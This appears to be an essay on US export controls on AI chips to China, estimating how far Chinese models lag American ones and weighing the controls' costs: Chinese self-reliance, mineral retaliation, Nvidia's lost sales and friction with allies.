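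On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. CAISI fixed its own list of tests before it saw any results, and included two whose questions the developers could not have trained on. On one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer that prepares for the public tests, deliberately or not, will look stronger on them than on tests it has never seen.

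CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that data from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's show a widening one. The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI published its method and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. The hacking score is a weaker part of the evaluation, because CAISI partly inferred it from a subset of the tasks and it makes up a fifth of the total.

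### Shorter lags in the summer of 2026

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and found the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

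The lag on CAISI's tests shrank when Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in hacking to Opus 4.6, then four months old. CAISI would be unlikely to publish this if it were trying to exaggerate the American lead. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro and well below Opus 4.6's 60%. Zhipu claimed that in coding the model fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most.

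Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It ranked above Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed American lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results of joint testing by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also asked for working exploits of 41 browser flaws. Kimi K3 never achieved full control over what the target runs, the most serious kind of exploit, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

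*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), uses early results to estimate where Kimi K3 would fall on Epoch AI's index. The estimate puts it between two OpenAI models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The same calculation on Artificial Analysis's index gives a lag of less than two months.

| Chinese model | Who measured, and how | Lag in months |
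|---|---|---|
| Best available, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, all fields | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, all fields | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, hacking only | 4 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

### Why the measurements disagree

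The choice of tests explains much of the spread. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, as scaling01 notes, and Chinese developers have worked hard on both. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to difficult tests, including research-level mathematics, where Kimi K3 was still behind an OpenAI model from December. Chinese models' results have varied between kinds of test for some time. In CAISI's tests in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, against 92% for GPT-5, but 40% on a hacking test, where GPT-5 scored 74%.

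Gaps in percent are the hardest to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March, a figure that Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports as near parity. It comes from a leaderboard of users' preferences. If the leading model had a score of about 1,500, which is typical of such leaderboards, 2.7% would be 40 points, and:

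chance that users prefer the leader = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56%

The percentage gap means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% but leave the 56% preference unchanged. That preference also comes from votes on answers to everyday questions, which good models all handle well.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, follows the LiveBench ranking of test scores instead. It put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Converting such a gap into months depends on how fast the leading models are improving on the same test. Suppose the best American model scores 80 and a Chinese one is 3% behind, at 77.6. The lag is 2.4 months if the best American score rises by a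 point a month, but 8 months if it rises by only 0.3 points a month because the test leaves little room for improvement.

Estimates of the lag from a single index range from four to about seven months, depending on the method. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones closed. The four-month estimate counts an open model as having caught up if the closed one is not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. Requiring the open model to have a strictly higher score raises the estimate to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, which implies a lag of about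 seven months.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Anthropic's staff could use its Mythos Preview model by 24 February 2026. A few outside partners got it on 7 April, and the public got the related Fable 5 on 9 June. Counting from the first date instead of the last adds three and a half months to a Chinese developer's measured lag. Most published figures use public or official release dates, so they understate the lead of developers that delay releasing their best models.

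All these figures give the age of the American model that China has now matched. They don't predict how long China will take to match the newest one. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on Epoch AI's index and found that it would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release in April 2026, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. This forecast assumes that the trend continues, but it is closer to what a planner in Washington wants to know.

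The newest estimates, from the autumn of 2026, conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the gap had narrowed to about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The state-owned newspaper also quotes Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as saying that the lag had fallen to two or three months. In late November, Ahmed warned in Tom's Hardware that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime, and each new American model lengthens the lag until China responds. The best-supported estimate of the lag in general ability in 2026 is four to eight months. The lag is shorter for everyday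 coding and probably longer on tests that developers can't prepare for.

### From lag to delay

If Chinese models are eight months behind and would have been five months behind without the controls, the controls have caused a delay of three months:

delay = lag with the controls − lag without them

Nobody has observed how much of the lag the controls explain, because nobody can see how Chinese models would have developed without them. People on both sides of the debate still tend to infer the delay from the lag alone. In CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), McGuire writes that limiting China's compute has helped the United States to its seven-month lead, and that closing the loopholes would stretch the lead to years. That wording leaves open whether the controls account for one month of the lead or six. Critics make the opposite mistake when they take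 a short lag as proof that the controls have failed. If Chinese developers would have caught up without the controls, then the controls caused all of a four-month lag.

Epoch AI's index begins in January 2023, three months after the first rule, so it cannot be used to compare the lag before and after the controls. Part of the American lead it first recorded was older than the controls, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Zhang thinks China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough, which would mean the lag shrank while Washington was tightening the rules. That is evidence against the controls having had a large effect, though the lag might have shrunk faster without them.

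Limited capital could also explain the lag. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in Stanford's latest count. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to the House Select Committee in April 2026, attributed Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital. Zhipu's entire 2025 revenue of $105 million would have bought 3,500 H200s at $30,000 each, so it could not have matched OpenAI's purchases even without the controls. Its stock-market value has since risen about tenfold, to $65 billion, and capital should now be less of a constraint. The effects of the controls and of a lack of capital are also hard to separate, because investors are less willing to fund a laboratory that can't buy chips.

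American developers also started earlier and had more practice with very large training runs. The controls may themselves be slowing the spread of that skill, because engineers learn to manage 50,000 chips by working with that many. A general difference in talent is a weaker explanation, since China publishes more AI research than any other country.

Other factors make the lag shorter than it would otherwise be under the controls. Distillation gives Chinese developers some of the results of American research, and smuggled and rented chips give them hardware that the rules were meant to deny them. China also bought chips while it still could. Gregory Allen, an expert on the controls at CSIS, told Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, when the A800 and H800 were still legal. A stockpile postpones the effect of a ban, so the models of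 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of what the controls can do once those chips are out of date.

### What a compute gap would predict

A simple model gives some idea of how large the delay might be. Suppose that ability depends only on training compute, that the American frontier's compute grows g-fold every year, and that Chinese developers always have one k-th as much. They reach today's American level once growth has made up the factor k, which happens after t years, where g^t = k:

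lag = ln k ÷ ln g

At the end of 2025, the United States had an estimated five times as much compute as China could use. Frontier training compute has been growing roughly fourfold a year, and at that rate a fivefold gap corresponds to a lag of about 14 months. The observed lag is around half that.

Better algorithms account for some of the difference. If they also make each operation four times as useful every year, and both countries adopt them at once, the effective compute at the frontier grows sixteenfold:

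lag = ln 5 ÷ ln 16 ≈ 0.58 years, or 7 months

The match with Epoch AI's average is partly luck, since both fours are round guesses. Chinese developers don't learn every American method immediately, but they can copy approaches that others have shown to work, and distillation saves them some work. The gap in training compute is also smaller than the gap in chips if a Chinese laboratory puts most of its chips into a single model while an American rival uses its own to serve hundreds of millions of users.

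Models with similar ability can differ greatly in training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, score almost the same on the index, at 148.2 and 147.4. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, about 86 times as many. If algorithms become four times as efficient each year, six months of progress would explain only a factor of two. Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative, and xAI may have used its chips badly, but no plausible correction removes the whole difference.

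For the delay, what matters is how much larger the controls made the compute gap. If it would have been k₀ without them:

delay = ln(k ÷ k₀) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

For k = 5 this gives:

| Compute gap without controls (k₀) | Delay if only compute grows (4 times a year) | Delay if algorithms improve too (16 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 7 months |
| Twofold | 8 months | 4 months |
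| Threefold | 4 months | 2 months |
| Fourfold | 2 months | 1 month |

If China had 20 to 25% of the world's AI chips, in line with its share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, and the United States had about 60%, the United States would have between two and three times as many chips as China. The delay would then be two to four months if algorithms keep improving. The gap between individual training runs may be a better guide than national totals. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as many operations as training Kimi K2.5. With k = 11 and k₀ = 3, the delay is nearly six months.

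These results depend on assumptions that nobody can check closely, and Beijing's own refusal to let in American chips also affects k. The model is still useful for judging bigger claims. If algorithms improve fourfold a year, the controls would have to widen the compute gap about 250-fold to cause a two-year delay, and Chinese developers would have to find no other way to catch up. Besides a shortage of chips, the lead "measured in years" that McGuire expects from tighter controls would therefore require American developers to stop sharing their methods, or progress to speed up for whoever has the most compute.

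The formula also suggests that the delay will grow if the hardware gap does. At sixteenfold annual growth, each doubling of the gap, k, adds three months. If American companies keep adding compute faster than China, as they seem to have done in 2026, the controls could cause a longer delay in 2028 than they do now.

### The search for a causal estimate

Economists usually estimate the effect of a policy by comparing those it hit with similar ones it missed:

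effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, use this approach, called difference-in-differences, to study the finances of Chinese firms subject to American controls. A large database of company accounts lets them compare the affected firms with many unaffected ones. But a firm's profits are a poor indicator of when it will release its next model. A laboratory may lose money and still release a model on time, or become very profitable by selling a substitute for a banned product.

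The chip rules don't allow a comparison between affected and unaffected AI developers in China, because they applied to every Chinese developer from the same day, and all of the leading ones, perhaps ten, need advanced chips. Economists can make that kind of comparison for a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China that might serve the military. The rule at first covered only 77 categories of product, so some firms needed the restricted products and others didn't.

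Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measure AI development more directly in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often programmers copied software projects related to language models in the weeks around major American policy events. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones, and the difference was largest around the export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and adapting them efficiently.

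This fits the idea that a shortage of chips pushes developers towards efficiency and open models, but it doesn't establish that the controls were the cause. New models and new rules often arrive within weeks of each other, and either could prompt a burst of copying. China was also promoting open-source software long before 2022. Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and they measure activity, which can rise while progress slows. If the controls did make Chinese researchers more inventive with the chips they had, that offset part of the lost compute, and the simple model overstates the delay.

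Europe is the closest available comparison group. The French developer Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, yet its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, against 139.3 for DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier. Unrestricted access to chips is not enough to keep a country near the frontier. But Europe has had less money for AI than China and a much smaller domestic technology industry, so its lag doesn't show how far behind China would have been without the controls.

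Comparing Chinese developers might help show how much of the lag the controls explain. Zhipu is on the Entity List, yet it produced GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release. If the listing had set Zhipu back a year, it should have fallen behind Moonshot and DeepSeek, but it didn't. However, other rules already denied Zhipu the best chips before it was listed, and one company's record can't show the effect of those rules. A proper study would need data on how many chips each developer could use and when, which the companies keep secret.

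### Delay in use and in research

Months of lag in the best released model may be a poor measure of the controls' effect. A developer short of chips will prioritise its flagship model, because that brings customers, investors and official approval, and will cut back elsewhere. The shortage would then show up in how many people can use the model and how many experiments the developer can run.

There is some direct evidence that chip shortages have delayed the wide use of Chinese models. McGuire notes in CFR's discussion that when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it admitted that it lacked the chips to serve the Pro version to most customers. Cunningham estimates that by July DeepSeek's Huawei chips could plausibly handle its paid traffic, so its delay in wide deployment may have lasted only a few months. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions that same month for lack of compute, according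 to a summary of South China Morning Post reporting published by the Observatorio Global at UDLAP, a Mexican university. The summary also cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argues that the controls have slowed the expansion of Chinese AI without stopping its development. A sudden rush of customers could overwhelm an American company too, but it could rent more Nvidia chips.

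China's best model trails by months, but the number of agents China can run is likely to trail by years because it depends on total national compute. If China's usable compute, about a fifth of the American total at the end of 2025, doubled every year, it would take log₂ 5, or about 2.3 years, to reach that 2025 total. More efficient models let a country do more with each chip, but the United States can use them too. If the compute gap would have been twofold to threefold without the controls, as assumed earlier, the controls account for roughly 9 to 16 months of the 2.3 years.

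Michael Horowitz, also writing for CFR, thinks competition for adoption matters more than competition on performance. He notes that DeepSeek priced V4 at a quarter or less of what its American competitors charge, and that a cheap model that is good enough can spread very widely. CAISI found a smaller cost advantage when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

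Over 30 days in September and October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and was the most-used model there. These figures seem to support Horowitz, but they are not evidence that China has plenty of chips, because anyone can run an open-weight model. CAISI itself ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia H200s and B200s, and a request from Chicago to a Chinese model may be processed without leaving Illinois. Publishing the weights lets a Chinese developer reach foreign users on other people's hardware despite the chip shortage, but it does much less for a hospital in Chengdu that has to use a Chinese data centre.

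Beijing also seems to care most about domestic use. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment across the economy, which the controls constrain "to some extent". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption to limited compute and capital as well as official priorities. If the compute shortage affects deployment most, the controls interfere with China's main goal even when its models do well on tests.

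The effect on research is harder to see. Suppose an American laboratory has enough compute to try 100 ideas in a year, and five of them work. A Chinese laboratory with a fifth of the compute tries 20 and finds one that works. If it can learn the other four from published papers, former employees of its rivals or distillation, its next model will contain all five, a few months after the American model. Anyone comparing the released models would see a short lag, but not that four of the five ideas came from elsewhere.

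Remarks by Chinese experts are consistent with this. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own rather than improvements to existing approaches, and listed high-end chips among the things it still lacks. A culture of fast imitation or pressure for quick commercial results could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from his remark how much is due to chips. Relying on American ideas also leaves Chinese developers exposed. If American companies published less and blocked distillation more effectively, a laboratory that had been finding one in five of its ideas itself would fall behind faster, even if the chip rules didn't change.

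## Costs of the controls: Chinese self-reliance, retaliation and lost sales

The controls cost Nvidia customers in China, provoke Chinese limits on minerals that American factories need, and draw allied governments into the quarrel. Critics make a more serious charge, which is that the controls are self-defeating:

1. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips and machines have to buy Chinese ones.
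2. Their orders give Chinese suppliers money and practice, so the products improve.
3. In time the products become good enough that nobody in China needs the American version.
4. The United States then has neither the market nor the power to threaten a cut-off.

To test this, it isn't enough to show that Chinese suppliers have improved since 2022, because they were improving before. The question is whether they would be weaker today without the controls, which push in both directions:

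effect on a Chinese supplier = gain from customers who can't buy abroad − loss from inputs it can't buy abroad

Whether the controls have strengthened a Chinese supplier depends on the supplier. Naura, which makes chip-making equipment, has gained many customers and lost access to some foreign components. Huawei has also gained customers but lost much more than Naura. TSMC was making Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019 on a then-leading process, and without the controls Huawei would probably still have access to TSMC's factories and be able to buy Samsung's memory. The controls have therefore probably made Chinese toolmakers stronger and Huawei's AI chips worse, though Huawei sells more of them.

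### Chinese suppliers before and after 2022

Beijing began its largest effort to build a chip industry in 2014. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts public funding so far at about $150 billion. Chinese companies were supposed to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. CSIS argues that the controls made customers more willing to buy from Chinese suppliers, which the subsidies had failed to do. Chinese chipmakers used to have good reason to prefer proven American machines, but after 2022 they couldn't be sure they would still be able to get spare parts for them in two years.

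The best evidence that the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance comes from chip-making equipment. Before the controls, and after years of state support, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15% of their home market. They had 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. Many of the machines they sold probably make older chips, for which American equipment mostly stayed legal, so fear of future controls may have mattered as much as the controls themselves. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales to China were still growing, but far more slowly than they would have if Chinese factories hadn't been replacing American machines wherever they could.

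Some of that rise would have come anyway, because chipmakers take years to trust a new toolmaker. If the Chinese share would have reached 20 to 25% by 2025 without the controls, then the controls account for 10 to 15 percentage points of the rise.

Other figures in CSIS's account are weaker evidence. It links a 9.8% fall in Chinese chip output in 2022 to the controls, but BIS issued its first AI chip rule in October of that year, too late to explain most of the fall. CSIS also cites a forecast that domestic chips will make up 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share can rise without any growth in Chinese production. If Chinese companies buy 1 million foreign chips and 500,000 domestic ones, the domestic share is a third. If foreign purchases then halve and domestic purchases stay the same, the domestic share rises to 50%.

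Chinese chip designers have more customers than before. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which are said to be comparable to the H20, and that at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips.

How much the orders help Huawei improve its chips depends on whether it was short of money. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to *Two Can Play at That Game*, a pseudonymous newsletter essay (Jordamøn 2026). Nvidia now takes in $12 billion in under ten days. But Huawei was already spending about $25 billion a year on research, so it did not lack money. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that the fundamental constraint is access to advanced manufacturing equipment.

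The second premise is therefore weak for Huawei as long as the equipment controls hold, but strong for Chinese toolmakers, whose progress could eventually make those controls useless. CSIS mentions reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen has built an extreme-ultraviolet machine, partly with parts from old ASML tools. A prototype is still far from a machine that can print wafers continuously, but China would have had less reason to build one if ASML had been free to sell it extreme-ultraviolet machines.

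Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards a goal of over 70% self-sufficiency across the whole chip industry by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the goal was "not credible" for leading-edge chips, though possible for older components and packaging. Rasser concedes that a self-sufficient China would be more likely to surprise the United States, but denies that Washington could have kept China dependent for good.

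Both sides expect China to become independent, but they disagree about when and how much will be lost in the process. For example, if China would have replaced American AI chips by 2040 without the controls but will do so by 2034 with them, the US is giving up six years of possible influence in the 2030s in exchange for a Chinese chip shortage now. That trade is worthwhile if the next few years of AI matter most, but not if progress is slow and steady.

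### What Beijing's refusals show

Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and admitted only a small part of the H200s that Washington licensed in 2026. Jordamøn blames American policy for this, arguing that each time Washington revoked access and then restored it, Chinese planners had more reason to think they could not rely on American chips. The chronology gives this some support. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's A100 freely before October 2022, but in the case of the H20, Washington blocked legal sales and then allowed them again in return for payment, all within about four months.

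A simpler explanation may be that Beijing shuts out foreign products once a Chinese company can offer something usable. It limits American AI chips, for which Huawei sells a substitute, but Chinese factories have bought as many Dutch lithography tools as they could get. The supply of foreign lithography tools is no more secure than that of foreign chips, so distrust of foreign suppliers can't be the whole reason. If this explanation is right, Beijing would eventually have restricted Nvidia even without the controls, though probably later than it did.

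The refusals show that Beijing will accept slower AI development now for the sake of independence, but they aren't evidence that Chinese companies want the same thing. Tencent and ByteDance took the H200s they could get, and mainland buyers were paying high prices for more. A similar split appeared in November 2026, when Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after he resigned. Chinese investors welcomed his return, while state-backed media renewed their calls for self-reliance, according to *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

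### Retaliation

China has usually answered American chip rules within days or weeks, mostly by restricting minerals:

| Date | What came before | China's measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The first US chip rules and allied talks on tools | Ban on Micron's memory in critical infrastructure | Micron said about half its sales to companies based in China were at risk |
| August 2023 | Dutch and Japanese controls on chip tools | Export licences for gallium and germanium | Exports stopped for a month, then partly resumed |
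| December 2023 | Tighter US chip rules in October | Export licences for graphite | Exports continued under licence |
| December 2024 | US controls on HBM, one day earlier | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Some trade moved to third countries |
| April 2025 | US tariffs | Export licences for seven rare earths | Shortages of magnets; Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week |
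| October 2025 | US rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | Worldwide controls on rare earths | Truce, with both sides suspending their rules |

The gallium and germanium measures did limited harm. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on both metals would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. Traders also found ways around the ban. Reuters reported that in the five months from December 2024 the United States imported more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico than in almost the previous three years combined.

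Rare earths gave China much more power, because carmakers and arms manufacturers need rare-earth magnets and had few other sources. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced controls modelled on America's foreign direct product rule. A German company exporting magnets to the United States would have needed a licence from Beijing if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the magnets' value. China also planned to review rare-earth exports for use in advanced chips case by case.

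Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed a truce. China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States suspended its ownership rule, which had been in force for six weeks, for the same period. The American suspension is the clearest case of Chinese retaliation getting a US export control suspended. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 November 2026.

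BIS's rule on rented chips, issued on 16 November 2026, tested the truce. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), and the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same week.

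On 24 November China extended the suspension of its minerals ban, three days before the suspension would have lapsed. Letting it lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate without announcing a new measure. Soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

According to the Straits Times, Beijing is holding back because Xi wants calm before a party congress in 2027 and prefers to deal directly with Trump. Beijing is also waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. The Institute for Progress had expected rented foreign data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, so strict enforcement would hurt China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch". The pause on extra rare-earth controls ends on 10 January, and the minerals suspension now follows the same timetable.

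Restraint of this kind still disadvantages the United States. Before tightening any rule, officials have to consider whether China might restrict rare earth exports in response, and nobody can count the controls they decide not to issue.

China can also put pressure on individual companies. According to Game Industry Library (2026), its antitrust regulator has preliminarily found that Nvidia broke the conditions of its takeover of Mellanox, a networking company, by selling China weakened chips to comply with American controls. If the finding stands, Nvidia faces penalties in China.

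### What Nvidia lost

Nvidia's Chinese revenue, including Hong Kong, comes from a table in its annual report that edgar.tools' *Segment Information* reproduces:

| Year ending | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

These figures assign revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters. Nvidia previously used the shipping destination, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains. All sales to a Chinese server maker now count as revenue from China, even if it sells its servers abroad. The figures also include products other than AI chips. On an older count, China provided $7.1 billion, or 26% of Nvidia's revenue, in the year to January 2022, the last full year before the controls.

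Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers doubled in a year when the controls were already in force, largely because it could sell the H20. Sales fell after Commerce required a licence for that chip in April 2025. That quarter, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales the next quarter. AMD expected a charge of up to $800 million for its equivalent chip.

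If China had stayed at 20% of Nvidia's revenue, it would have bought $49 billion of the company's products in the year to January 2026, when the rest of the world bought $196 billion. Huang gave a similar figure in August 2025, when he called China a $50 billion opportunity for that year. Actual sales to China fell $29 billion short of the $49 billion. That shortfall is a rough upper estimate of the loss, because Nvidia could not have made that many extra chips and Beijing was already discouraging purchases.

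### Lost sales during a shortage

When a company can sell everything it makes, losing a customer costs it only the difference between two orders:

cost of a lost sale = profit on the Chinese order − profit on the order that replaces it

Nvidia could have earned almost nothing from other buyers for the H20s in its warehouse in April 2025, because few buyers outside China wanted a deliberately weakened chip. The $4.5 billion charge was therefore a real loss. For an H200 that Nvidia has not yet built, it may be able to earn as much from other buyers as from China while components are scarce.

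Nvidia's recent results suggest that it is not short of customers. In August 2026 it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre chips to China. Revenue was $115.8 billion, including $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China, so Nvidia beat the forecast by more than $5 billion even without those sales. Its commitments to buy supplies also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

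It is also hard to argue that lost Chinese sales leave Nvidia short of money for research. The company made a profit of $65.3 billion in that quarter, more than two and a half times its revenue from China in the year to January 2025. The lost sales would matter more in a slump, when Nvidia would be looking for buyers and Huawei would still have its protected home market.

The November halt to H200 shipments may also be temporary. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) described the managers who took over from Huang as more cautious about China, but Huang returned within a week.

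Other suppliers are less able to make up for lost Chinese sales. Applied Materials expected the September 2025 ownership rule to cost it about $600 million in the following financial year, around 2% of its revenue, but the truce suspended the rule. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American suppliers of Chinese companies that came under export controls with similar unaffected firms. The affected suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, wiping out about $130 billion of value in total. These suppliers lost Chinese customers and did not find enough new ones elsewhere, and their revenue and employment fell.

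That study covers many kinds of goods and mostly predates the AI boom, so it is weak evidence about Nvidia in 2026. But it shows that Nvidia's experience is unusual, because most companies that lose a big customer don't have other buyers ready to replace it.

In 2020 the consulting firm BCG predicted that a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue within three to five years. Events have not tested that prediction, because the actual controls are far narrower and demand for AI chips has since transformed the industry.

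### Friction with allies

American companies account for 41% of the value added in chip-making equipment, and European and Japanese companies for 24% each, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. If the United States restricted only its own toolmakers, Chinese factories could often buy from Tokyo Electron instead, so American companies would lose sales without delaying China much. Allied cooperation is therefore very valuable, and the allies bear much of its cost.

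Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment in July 2023. Tokyo Electron earned almost half its revenue in China in the spring of 2024, so it had a lot to lose from further limits. Bloomberg reported that year that Chinese officials had threatened retaliation if Japan tightened its rules, and that Toyota, a carmaker with no part in the chip dispute, had told the Japanese government it feared losing access to minerals.

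The Netherlands had a similar experience with Nexperia, whose Chinese owner was on the Entity List. Dutch court records show that American officials warned in June 2025 that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would almost certainly have to leave for the company to avoid the coming ownership rule. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions on 30 September, the day after BIS issued the rule. The government denied acting under American pressure and cited bad management. China's export ban then disrupted European car factories, and weeks later Washington suspended the rule.

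Samsung and SK Hynix have spent tens of billions of dollars on memory plants in China, which need regular supplies of American tools and parts. BIS had given both companies standing permission to import these, but announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the permission at the end of the year. It then approved shipments for 2026 only, so the plants now depend on an annual decision by BIS. Losing the Chinese market for HBM has hurt the South Korean companies less, because Nvidia and others will buy all the HBM the two companies can make.

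American sales of H200s to China make it harder for Washington to ask its allies for tighter controls. A Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should turn away Chinese orders for older machines while Washington approves Nvidia's chip sales. The American answer is that a chipmaking machine, unlike a chip, adds to China's chip output for years. This is a good answer, but accepting it would mean ASML gives up more than Nvidia does.

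### The Cold War precedent

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. American Action Forum concludes that the controls delayed Soviet technology but didn't stop the Soviet Union from acquiring what it wanted.

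A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985, or about 0.2% of GDP, and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs.

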